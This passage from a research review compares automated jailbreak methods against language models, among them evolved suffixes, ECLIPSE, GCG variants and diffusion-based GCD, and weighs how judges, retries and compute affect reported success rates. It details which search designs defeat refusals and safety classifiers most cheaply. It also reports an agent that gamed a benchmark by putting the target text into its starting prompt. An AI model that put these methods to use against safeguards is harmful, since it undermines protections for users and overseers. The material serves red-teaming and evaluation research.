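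1. Add each suffix to 50 randomly chosen requests and collect the target's replies.
2. Score the suffix by how similar in meaning the replies are to a compliant opening, using a separate model that converts texts into lists of numbers and so makes them comparable.
3. Keep the best fifth of the population unchanged.
4. Pick pairs of suffixes, favouring high scorers, and join the first part of one to the last part of the other.
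5. Replace some tokens at random and start again.

The similarity score guides the search, as the loss does in GCG. Two refusals can get different scores, so the score is useful even before any request succeeds. But it is an indirect signal, because a politely worded refusal may resemble a compliant reply for reasons unrelated to compliance.

Lapid and colleagues ran 100 generations with populations of 10, 20 and 30, which took 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 queries. One run produces a universal suffix, so an attacker could reuse it on many requests without repeating the search. With the best of three similarity models, the suffixes succeeded on an average of 95.5% of new AdvBench requests with Vicuna-7B and 98.7% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

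These figures are hard to take at face value because they make Llama-2 look easier to attack than Vicuna, which contradicts nearly every other test of the two models. The likely reason is how Lapid and colleagues measured success. They instructed the target to begin with one fixed phrase if it knew the answer and another if it didn't, then counted a success if the reply began with the affirmative phrase and contained none of five refusal phrases. The suffix only had to change which opening the model chose. With this instruction and no suffix, Llama-2 already passed the test 16.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Vicuna. In one of the published successes, the reply begins as required and then gives what reads like advice on pest control. Extra queries didn't help. On Vicuna, the average success rate was 96.7% with the smallest population and 94.4% with the largest.

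*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design but found a much smaller effect. It also evolved universal suffixes for 100 generations, with ten candidates and 20 requests at a time, or roughly 20,000 queries. A reply's score rose the more it resembled the expected compliant answer and fell the more it resembled a refusal, and a reply had to pass a fixed threshold to count as a success. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, the success rate rose from 6.0% without a suffix to at most 19.6% with one. On Qwen2.5-3B, it was 92.9% without a suffix and slightly lower with one, presumably because this was a base model with little tendency to refuse.

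The fall from 98.7% to 19.6% suggests that the 2023 rates depended heavily on the instruction and the judge. It doesn't show that models have become more robust, because the judges and models differ. The two studies are weak evidence for evolving suffixes from text replies, at least compared with the results for rewriting.

Anifer and colleagues also compared two kinds of suffix on the Llama model. Suffixes of random tokens succeeded 12.0% of the time, while those that began as short sentences, which a language model wrote from randomly chosen words, succeeded 19.6% of the time. The difference is a reason to have a language model write the suffix.

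### ECLIPSE, between a suffix and a rewrite

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates*, built an attack called ECLIPSE that uses only the target's text replies. An attacker model reads the request and proposes eight short suffixes. The program adds each one to the unchanged request, sends it to the target, and has a small classifier score the reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). If no reply scores high enough, the program gives the attacker model up to ten earlier suffixes with their scores, and the model proposes eight more. Half of those examples are the highest-scoring so far, and the rest are picked at random so that the attacker model doesn't keep producing versions of one idea.

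A run lasts at most 50 rounds, or 400 suffixes per request, compared with GCG's 256,000 candidates. By default, the target model also generates the suffixes, so the attacker needs no other large model but has to send the target extra queries. Jiang and colleagues report an average success rate of 92% across three open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.4 times the rate for GCG.

ECLIPSE is a suffix attack because it leaves the request unchanged, but its suffixes work partly like rewrites. Jiang and colleagues observe that they are more natural than GCG's and closely related to the request, and that they often draw on the attacker model's knowledge of possible answers. In the umbrella example, the suffix might be "for a shop's rainy-day sale", which gives the model a different task without changing any word of the request. GCG's suffixes seldom have a meaning that could do this. ECLIPSE shows that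 text feedback can guide a search for suffixes efficiently, but readable suffixes may succeed for the same reasons as readable rewrites.

### Whether the model still answers the original request

Critics of rewriting object that a reworded request may no longer mean the same thing. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, say that PAIR and similar attacks often change the meaning of a request until it is effectively harmless. The model then complies, but the attacker doesn't get what they wanted. They call this loss the "jailbreak tax" and cite a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues as evidence that it is high for rewriting attacks. It is low for GCG, which keeps the request and adds to it. *LIAR* similarly objects that nothing in PAIR guarantees that a rewritten prompt keeps its original meaning. Both teams propose competing attacks, so they have an interest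 in the criticism, but the problem is real.

Suppose the rewriting model turns the request for a limerick about umbrellas into a question about why such limericks are popular, and the target responds with a helpful essay. A judge shown only the new prompt and the essay may conclude that the target complied, but it will notice that the limerick is missing if it also sees the original request.

Defenders of rewriting can argue that a good judge compares the answer with the original request. This argument is stronger for TAP than for PAIR. For TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues counted a success only if the target provided the information originally requested, and they checked the replies by hand. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues gave Llama Guard the rewritten prompt with the reply. Llama Guard checks for unsafe content, so it should not count a harmless essay as a success, but it could count an unsafe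 reply to a milder or different request. PAIR's success rates therefore measure how often it drew out unsafe text, which may be more often than it got an answer to the original request.

ECLIPSE's search has the same problem, because the classifier that guides it scores the reply without seeing the request. The problem hardly affects random variation, which keeps the original words, although garbled spelling can make them harder to read.

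Turbal and colleagues also note that PAIR's feedback contains no detailed measure of how close the target model is to producing a particular opening. This supports Hayase and colleagues' objection that rewriting attacks cannot force an exact string, a limit that changing the judge cannot remove.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *NonTextual Target Attack* that text-only attacks remain less effective than white-box ones because they lack gradients. Their own gradient attack searches for any unsafe reply instead of a fixed opening, and they report an average success rate of 96.8% on AdvBench requests with recent open models. They mainly compare it with other gradient attacks, which it beat by more than 40%. On Vicuna-13B, however, PAIR did better than GCG under the same judge. A gradient evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage when the rest of the attack differs. Measuring its contribution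 requires comparing searches with the same objective.

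## How much the gradient contributes

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and exact loss values to choose among them. Zou and colleagues did not test these two parts separately, so GCG's success does not establish that the gradient is essential. Hayase and colleagues tested the gradient's contribution by running a GCG-style search with and without it.

### Removing the gradient

They first improved the search. Ordinary GCG spreads its candidates over the whole suffix, so with 512 candidates and 20 positions it tries about 26 tokens in each position at every step. The improved version concentrates on the most promising position, so it needs far fewer candidates per step.

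Hayase and colleagues then compared three attacks that tried to make Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings. They counted how often each attack had to compute the target's loss. The table sets GCG's count at 100.

| Search | Where the swaps come from | Loss queries for the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | Gradient shortlist | 100 |
| Improved search | Gradient shortlist | About 50 |
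| Improved search | Random tokens | About 70 to 77 |

The last row gives a range because the paper says only that the random version outperforms GCG by about 30%. The count is 70 if that means 30% fewer queries, or 77 (100 divided by 1.3) if it means 1.3 times as much progress per query. Dividing each count by 50 shows that the improved search needs about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many queries without the gradient.

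The better search halved the number of queries, while the gradient reduced it by about a third. With the better search, an attacker could drop the gradient and still need fewer queries than GCG. However, the test did not include GCG's original search with random swaps. Hayase and colleagues expected that dropping the gradient from GCG could make the attack need too many queries to be practical, so they improved the search first. The gradient may save more queries in the original search than in theirs.

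Another of their experiments, mentioned earlier, suggests that the quality of the guidance can matter a lot. Taking the guidance from Vicuna-13B instead of the target, Vicuna-7B, roughly halved the success rate, although the search could still check exact losses on the target. We can't infer from this how random swaps would have done, because guidance that keeps directing the search to the wrong tokens may well be worse than none.

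Results on Vicuna can't settle the question, because it is only one small model from 2023 and was easy to attack. A shortlist helps more when useful swaps are rarer. Suppose that 1% of random swaps would help, compared with 3% of those on the shortlist. A batch of 100 random swaps then contains at least one useful swap 63% of the time, and a batch from the shortlist 95% of the time, so the shortlist makes a successful step 1.5 times as likely. If the figures are 0.01% and 0.03% instead, the chances are about 1% and 3%, so the shortlist makes a successful step three times as likely. The gradient could therefore help much more on a harder target than it did on Vicuna.

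### What later variants changed

Most suffix attacks since 2023 have kept the gradient and changed something else, such as the objective. I-GCG, by Jia and colleagues, uses more varied target openings, can change several tokens in one step, and uses easier requests to help it start on hard ones. GJO, by Junxiao Yang and colleagues, relaxes GCG's demands on the wording of the reply. Activation-Guided GCG, from Cakar, Guan and Kehe's *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), ignores the wording and minimises the model's internal refusal signal, much as part of the IRIS loss does. In runs of 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, suppressing the signal at every layer and token position worked better than suppressing it at the single most influential place.

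Others try to make the search faster. Probe sampling, from *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), uses a smaller model to help screen the candidates. Projected gradient descent works with continuous blends of tokens instead of swapping whole tokens. Cakar and colleagues report that their own continuous method, Soft-GCG, ran 33 times faster than standard GCG and succeeded more often. This is surprising because Soft-GCG closely resembles GBDA, an older method that also optimises blends of tokens and failed in nearly all the tests by Zou and colleagues. The larger models that Cakar and colleagues tried resisted their attacks within their limited budget, so the speed-up may not carry over to harder targets.

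*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps GCG's loss and its exact checks but replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one. This can't save much computation in GCG's usual set-up, where gradients account for less than 1% of the total. It would save more in methods that compute a gradient for every text they evaluate.

The largest recent gains come from searching more widely and choosing better among candidates. BOSS, the method by Xiao and colleagues described earlier, replaces one long run with several short ones and continues the best of them. *TACS* (Xiao, 2026) changes the rule for which candidate to keep. GCG keeps the one with the lowest current loss, while TACS also considers the first tokens of the reply and an estimate of how much further progress each candidate allows.

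Both papers optimised one suffix on 20 requests from HarmBench and tested it on 200, with 500 steps and 128 candidates per step. These are the success rates on the model used for the search:

| Variant | What it changes | Model | Ordinary GCG | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | Objective, swaps per step and starting point | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.7% | 29.8% |
| GJO | Objective | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.7% | 64.3% |
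| BOSS | Breadth of the search | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| TACS | Choice of candidate | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.8% | 77.8% |
| GJO | Objective | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| TACS | Choice of candidate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 96.0% |

All of these attacks use the gradient to propose swaps, so the gains show how much of the available information ordinary GCG failed to use. On Llama-3-8B, that information was enough to find a suffix that worked on nearly every request, but GCG found one that worked on a fifth of them.

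The exact sizes of the gains are less certain. GCG's rate on Llama-2 is 43.7% in one paper and 30.8% in the other, although the papers have the same first author and describe nearly the same set-up. The difference probably isn't due to chance, because the three runs behind the higher figure varied by only about one percentage point, but the prompt around the suffix may have differed. The test may also explain I-GCG's poor result, since I-GCG's method of moving from easy requests to hard ones isn't designed for finding a single suffix for all of them.

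BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the staged search, but the number of updates was the same, so the times should be similar unless the short runs shared the hardware more efficiently.

*TACS* contains some indirect evidence in favour of gradients. The method uses gradient statistics to estimate how much further progress each candidate will allow. When Xiao removed this estimate, the success rate fell from 96.0% to 80.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 77.8% to 67.5% on Llama-2. Gradients can therefore help an attacker choose among candidates as well as propose them. However, the method still did far better than GCG without the estimate.

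Xiao also found that after about step 350, the loss kept falling for GCG and GJO, but their success rates barely changed. A gradient helps an attacker reduce the loss, but it can't correct the loss function when lower values no longer lead to more successes.

The remaining variants change where the tokens go or how the suffixes are produced. SlotGCG, by Jeong and colleagues, inserts its tokens inside the request, at positions it selects using the model's attention. AmpleGCG, by Liao and Sun, trains a generator on suffixes that GCG has already found. The attacker needs gradients only to build the training set, and can then produce new suffixes with little compute. However, the tests by Rajput and Subramanyam showed that a learned generator may need dozens of attempts per request.

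### A comparison at equal compute

Researchers who introduce a new attack usually compare it with older ones at their default settings, on models and requests they choose themselves. *Claudini* (2026) offers a more even comparison because it tested 33 published methods with the same amount of computation. The project mainly aimed to have AI agents invent suffix optimisers by repeatedly writing, testing and revising attacks, and the researchers implemented the published methods to give the agents a starting point.

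Each method had to find a 15-token prompt that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The targets were random so that a method couldn't benefit from text the model was already likely to produce. The researchers used five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and allowed 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack. On a 7-billion-parameter model, that allows about 286,000 forward passes, counting only the prompt and the target, which is close to the 256,000 in an original GCG run.

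The table shows average loss over the five models for a selection of the methods. Lower is better.

| Method | Uses gradients? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM, the best method at default settings | Yes | 3.23 |
| GCG with tuned settings | Yes | 3.26 |
| TAO, a 2026 variant of GCG | Yes | 3.26 |
| MC-GCG | Yes | 3.88 |
| Probe sampling | Yes | 4.10 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | 4.44 |
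| AutoPrompt | Yes | 9.24 |
| Genetic search (Lapid and colleagues) | No | 10.51 |
| GBDA | Yes | 11.01 |
| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | No | 12.33 |
| Best-of-N, adapted | No | 15.73 |

(The names can cause confusion. MC-GCG is the method by Jia and colleagues that other papers call I-GCG. In *Claudini*, I-GCG refers to a different method, by Li and colleagues, and I-GCG-LSGM is a version of that one.)

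Three years of work on GCG produced less improvement than the individual papers suggest. Only seven of the other entries had a lower average loss than GCG at its default settings. An automatic search over GCG's settings, with 100 trials on one of the models, lowered its loss to 3.26, about the same as the best untuned variants. Many published gains over GCG may therefore partly reflect weak default settings. *Claudini* recommends comparing new attacks with tuned versions of the old ones. The best published method reached a loss of 2.51 with tuning, so some of the newer ideas do seem to help.

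Some methods did badly for reasons specific to this test. SlotGCG averaged about 11.2, but the researchers had filled half of its prompt with fixed random tokens to fit the test, so it had only half as many tokens to optimise. They also removed anything designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as extra weight on the first token of the reply. They warn that a low rank here doesn't mean a method is weak in general.

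These changes weakened the gradient-free attacks the most. Random search ran without the handwritten template, reused suffixes and score for a single opening word that it normally relies on. Best-of-N normally looks for one harmful reply among many random attempts, but here it had to reduce a loss one small change at a time.

Even so, the gap between GCG and the gradient-free methods is very wide. The published losses appear to be averages per token, in which case a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.4. On Llama-2, GCG reached a loss of 4.15, while the four gradient-free methods in the comparison had losses between 8.7 and 13.6, so at best they had barely made the target text more likely than chance. GCG's loss still corresponds to an average probability of only about 1.6% per token, which is usually far too low to produce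 the target text.

This gap is a less direct measure of the gradient's contribution than the test by Hayase and colleagues. Random search and the genetic algorithm differ from GCG in their whole search procedure, and the comparison doesn't include the random-swap version of the improved search. Having a gradient also doesn't guarantee a good result. GBDA did worse than the genetic algorithm, and AutoPrompt, which builds its shortlists from the same kind of gradient as GCG, had more than twice GCG's loss. Still, one would expect gradients to help more on this task, because forcing ten unrelated tokens is harder than forcing a readable sentence, so useful swaps are probably rarer.

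The agents' work supports the same reading. They had the gradient-free methods in their library, yet every attack that set a new record used gradients. The best agent-designed methods had an average loss of 1.85. The agents built these mainly by recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings, and most of their few new ideas were ways to get a stalled search moving again. But on Llama-2, the two methods with the lowest average losses scored 4.17 and 4.49, no better than ordinary GCG and clearly worse than tuned GCG, which scored 3.05.

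Some of the attacks also worked on tasks closer to real use. The researchers ran a second search against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their methods on one harmful query, and the researchers then tested each method on 40 others. The best agent-designed method succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 48% for the strongest published method. Its loss on those queries was also lower, at 0.23 compared with 0.91.

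For exact strings, a good starting prompt can matter more than either the gradient or the search. In the random-token test, the prompt was longer than the target, so one agent, running on GPT-5.5, put the target itself into the starting prompt. It reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, compared with 0.26 for the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 on the same model. The researchers excluded this result because it revealed nothing about search algorithms. Hayase and colleagues had used a similar starting prompt against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, with the same large benefit.

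### A strong attack without gradients

Turbal and colleagues show that a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, can supply good candidates in place of a gradient. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), starts with a prompt made entirely of blanks. At each step, the diffusion model suggests likely tokens for some of the positions and then drafts the rest, so that the target model receives a complete prompt. GCD needs the target's token probabilities to choose which candidate to keep, but it doesn't need the target's gradients. It is partly a rewriting attack, because it writes the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to a fixed request.

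They compared it with GCG and other attacks on 48 requests from JailbreakBench, with a limit of one hour per attack. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies.

| Target | Plain request | GCG | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.2% | 68.8% | 97.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 77.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 4.2% | 70.8% |

GCD's results are impressive, particularly on the 70-billion-parameter model, but the comparison is unfair to GCG in two ways. First, Turbal and colleagues saved computation by compressing the target models to four bits per weight. When they ran GCG on the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, its success rate was 25.0% instead of zero. They suspect that compression makes the gradient estimates less accurate. Second, GCD continues after its first success, uses a judge model to collect at least eight working prompts, and has another model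 pick the best, while GCG had no selection stage. GCD's success rate on Llama-3-8B was still 85.4% when the final selector was replaced with a random pick from the prompts that the first judge scored highest, but that version depends on the first judge.

The selection stage can't explain all of GCD's advantage, because GCD was also better at reducing the loss. On Llama-3-8B, its average minimum loss was 0.073, compared with 0.288 for GCG, and its loss was close to zero within about 100 steps. At the published settings, GCD tests 64 candidates per step for at most 800 steps. The maximum total of about 51,000 is a fifth of the number in a standard GCG run, although each candidate also requires work by the diffusion model.

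Turbal and colleagues also tested the role of the target model's scores by choosing among the diffusion model's suggestions at random instead of by loss. The share of runs that produced the exact target opening fell from 100% to zero. GCD doesn't need the target model's gradient because another model supplies plausible candidates, but it still needs some way to measure progress on the target model.

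GCD requires the target to return probabilities for text the attacker supplies, which limits where an attacker can use it. OpenAI's API stopped returning these probabilities in 2023. All the tests of GCD used open models, where the attacker could have computed gradients anyway.

### When gradients pay

For an attacker who has the weights, calculating the gradient adds only about 0.6% to the compute needed to test candidates in a standard GCG run. If the gradient reduces the number of candidates by about 30%, as it did on Vicuna, it saves about fifty times the compute it uses. It is less obvious that the gradient is worth using in continuous methods such as GBDA, which calculate one at every step and use nearly all of their compute to do so.

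An attacker without the weights has to make up for the missing gradient with more queries. On the Vicuna figures, a search that would cost $1 with the gradient would cost about $1.50 without it, an increase that would hardly deter anyone. The results on random tokens suggest a much larger increase when the attacker needs exact control over the output. The increase is probably smallest when the attacker only wants the reply to open with a particular word and already has a good template or a suffix that worked before. With that help, random search succeeded on every test request with Llama-3-8B, while GCG succeeded on only a fifth of requests in Xiao's tests of the same model. The two tests used different requests and judges, but with a gap this wide, the gradient does not appear to have been the deciding factor.

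Access to the weights also lets an attacker target a model's internal activations, as IRIS and Activation-Guided GCG do. Someone who sees only probabilities or text can't measure the target model's activations, however many queries they send.

The compressed Llama-3-8B resisted GCG completely but complied with 85% of requests under GCD. A defence that merely makes gradients less informative would produce the same pattern, so developers who test their own models with GCG should also use at least one strong attack that doesn't use gradients.

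## Whether the reported success rates and costs can be compared

Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 2% to 56%, even when each suffix has to work for only one request. Chao and colleagues reported 2%, and Zou and colleagues reported 56%. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported 32% in *HarmBench*, and Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) reported 36% in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

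On Vicuna-13B, the choice of test changes which attack looks stronger. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR, which needs only the model's text replies, succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%. Boreiko and colleagues found 19% for PAIR and 70% for GCG. The two groups used different requests and judges, and Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model a system prompt that stressed safety.

### What counts as a success

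The simplest judge checks a reply against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. An exact-match judge checks for one particular string. Some researchers instead ask a language model or people to grade the reply. The umbrella example shows how much the results of these methods can differ.

| Reply to "Write a limerick about umbrellas" | No refusal phrase | Exact opening | Grader that looks for a limerick |
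|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is a limerick about umbrellas. Umbrellas have kept people dry for centuries." | Success | Success | Failure |
| "I'm sorry about the weather! This may help", then a good limerick | Failure | Failure | Success |
| "Here you go", then a good limerick | Success | Failure | Success |

Checking replies for refusal phrases mostly overstates the success rate. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced real replies with random harmless paragraphs, the refusal-phrase judge from AdvBench wrongly counted about 72% of them as successes. They also found that cutting off replies at different lengths can change the success rate by up to 30%, probably because a longer reply has more room for a refusal. Exact matching understates the success rate when the attacker only wants compliance, since many of the harmful replies that PAL obtained didn't begin with the chosen opening.

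*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far automatic judges depart from human opinion. Five people rated replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers took the median rating for each of 1,361 replies. On average, a judge that looks for refusal phrases scored replies 0.484 too high. The grading prompt from PAIR scored them 0.152 too high, and HarmBench's classifier was off by 0.013.

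The refusal-phrase judge was more generous to some attacks than to others, which made its ranking unreliable. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highest tended to be ones that people rated low. HarmBench's classifier had a correlation of 0.82. The jailbreaks included prompts from social media and translations into less common languages, so these correlations may differ for suffix attacks.

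People also need a definition of success before they can apply it. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the answer contains mistakes, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability. Souly and colleagues want to know whether the answer would help the attacker. Their judge, also called StrongREJECT, uses the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

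where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A clumsy four-line poem about umbrellas might count as a full success in HarmBench, but with ratings of 0.5 and 0.25 it would score only 0.375 here.

This difference matters more if jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, as Souly and colleagues found in 2024. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) states the opposite in its title, for frontier models attacked with 28 jailbreaks. Most of those jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and 19 disguise the text with ciphers, so the paper doesn't directly test GCG-style suffixes either.

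### How judge errors change a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. If an attack really succeeds on a share α of requests, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures the judge accepts) × (1 − α).

Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and measured both kinds of error for six judges. Putting three of their results into the formula gives the following:

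| Judge | Real successes missed | Failures accepted | Measured rate if the true rate is 50% | Measured rate if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 18% | 4% | 43% | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's prompt | 42% | 3% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama-3-70B with Boreiko and colleagues' prompt | 6% | 10% | 52% | 14% |

The last two judges are the same model with different instructions. One of them reports a much lower rate for a strong attack, mainly because it misses real successes. False alarms matter more for a weak attack, and about two thirds of the successes reported in the bottom right cell would be false.

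Using the same judge throughout doesn't fully solve this because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, error rates can differ between models and between attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Nonsense suffixes may also draw more confused replies that judges wrongly count as successes, which would inflate the success rates of GCG and random search compared with PAIR.

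An attacker's program can also exploit the judge that guides its search. Mazeika and colleagues criticise the original PAIR and TAP papers for using the same judge to guide the search and to score the result. HarmBench therefore has a separate classifier to use during the search.

Prompt injection allows a stricter check, because a tester can see whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, such as sending an e-mail. Hofer and colleagues compared what agents did with the verdicts of the GPT-5-mini judge that guided their version of TAP. The judge missed no real successes, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and 29.4% on GPT-5. It assessed whether the agent's first response showed an intention to obey, and an agent can agree to act and then fail.

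Providers also withdraw models used as judges. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to US crime, switched its judge from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash after Google withdrew the older model. The paper warns that its later results are not directly comparable with its main ones, although the grading instructions stayed the same.

### The Resurgence study

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same GCG attacks with two judges. They attacked three open models with between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters, using AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful computer scripts that GPT-4o had written. They ran each attack ten times from different random seeds and averaged the results. These are the success rates, in per cent:

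| Requests | Judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 93.3 | 68.7 | – |
| AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6 | 39.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding | No refusal phrase | 92.7 | 80.6 | – |
| Coding | GPT-4o | 66.1 | 63.4 | 12.3 |

On AdvBench, the refusal-phrase judge gave success rates about 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did. It was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the usual refusal phrases. GPT-4o's figures may still be too high, because its prompt included the reply but not the request, so a harmful answer to a different question would have counted as a success.

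Whether a new attack looked like an improvement also depended on the judge. Tan and colleagues tested T-GCG, a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to explore more widely. On Llama-3.2-1B, when success was judged by refusal phrases, T-GCG's better setting raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6%. When GPT-4o was the judge, the rate fell from 39.9% to 37.8%. Both changes are within the variation between runs, so the results show no clear difference between T-GCG and GCG.

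Tan and colleagues conclude that coding requests are more vulnerable at every model size. The evidence is good for Llama and reasonable for GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen the difference is too small to mean much, and it reverses slightly when success is measured by refusal phrases. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model is worse at detecting harm in code than in prose. The coding requests may also be milder, since some scripts that an attacker could misuse have ordinary uses too. Success rates without the suffix would help to separate these explanations, but they report none for the two smaller models.

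Tan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more robust, because the success rate fell at each step up in size. Three models can't establish this, especially when each comes from a different developer with its own training data and methods. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one that reasons before it answers. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes within six families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between families but no link between size and robustness. Tan and colleagues therefore quite likely mistook differences in training for an effect of size.

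The search was also short. Each run tested 20,000 candidates (100 per step for 200 steps), about 8% of the standard number. The 4.0% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B is best read as what a short search can achieve, since a harder model may need a longer one.

Small models are still useful for this kind of work because a researcher can run every attack ten times to see how much of a result is luck. Tests on them also show a gap between judges that is large enough to matter when reading older papers. But models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters often can't write a competent answer to a difficult request. Tests on them therefore give little evidence of how much help an attacker would get from a larger model, and none about a commercial product with filters around the model.

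### Repeated tries

If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A paper could truthfully report either figure as the attack's success rate.

The 92% assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of success on each try. If instead one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, the average for a single try is still 5%, but 50 tries also succeed on only 5% of requests. If half of the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none, 50 tries succeed on about 50%. Converting a single-try rate into a 50-try rate, or the reverse, therefore requires results for individual requests.

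Hofer and colleagues tested two versions of TAP on GPT-5, one that wrote an injection for a specific task and one that wrote an injection for many tasks. The success rates per try were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.7%. They ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times. The version for specific tasks succeeded at least once on about 14% of tasks, and the version for many tasks on 30%. With 24 independent tries at these rates, both would have reached about two thirds.

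Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier paper's comparison of attacks ignored how many tries each attack got. That paper reported success rates on Llama-2-13B-Chat of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sends each request with 49 different sampling settings, collects eight replies for each setting, and has a model pick the most harmful of the 392. GCG got one reply to its final suffix. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. A fairer test would have let GCG try 392 of the 500 suffixes its search had produced.

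They also tested repetition without an attack, sending plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each with the model's randomness set very high. At least one try succeeded on 83% of requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, with about 50 tries each, the best result on this model was 88%, for the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The judges weren't identical, but a gap this small gives little reason to credit the attack. However, the requests were unusually easy. Some asked harmless questions about dating apps, and in the earlier comparison plain requests succeeded 31% of the time in a single try. Repetition would probably achieve much less on requests that Llama-2 nearly always refuses.

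An ensemble, such as the one Zou and colleagues tried on commercial models, also raises the success rate by giving each request several tries, each with a different prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured this effect for the three instruction templates that come with PAIR. On Mistral-7B, with up to three prompts per template, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. If the templates' failures had been independent, the combined rate would have been 93%, so the templates failed on the same requests more often than independence would predict.

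Restarts have the same effect when a researcher keeps the best of several runs, and so does a search over an attack's settings. Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a substitution cipher. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the settings averaged 16%, but every request succeeded with at least one setting. They recommend that papers report all three numbers. The best setting's rate shows what a well-prepared attacker can do with one try, but the combined rate across all settings matters more to a defender whose attackers can keep trying.

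### Why costs don't line up

Papers measure cost in GPU hours, loss evaluations, API calls or dollars, and none of these converts neatly into the others.

GPU hours depend on the hardware and the length of the text. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes for one GCG suffix on a 7-billion-parameter model with an A100 processor. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on the newer H200, with a 4-billion-parameter model and slightly fewer candidates than a standard run. Most of the difference probably comes from Hofer and colleagues' longer prompts, because every pass had to process an agent's instructions, tools and data as well as the suffix.

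Counting loss evaluations removes the effect of hardware, but it counts a pass through a small model the same as a pass through a large one. Boreiko and colleagues instead count arithmetic operations, which accounts for model size and text length. By this measure, random search with its template took a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, about a third of the budget that *Claudini* gave each attack. Outsiders can't count operations for a closed model because its size is secret.

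API calls also differ in cost. A PAL query may request a single token of output, whereas a TAP query requests a full reply, and TAP adds the cost of running the models that write and grade its prompts. On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL's first success cost less than a fifth as much as TAP's, although PAL may send thousands of queries and TAP typically sends only dozens. An attacker would therefore choose PAL to save money but TAP if the number of queries were limited.

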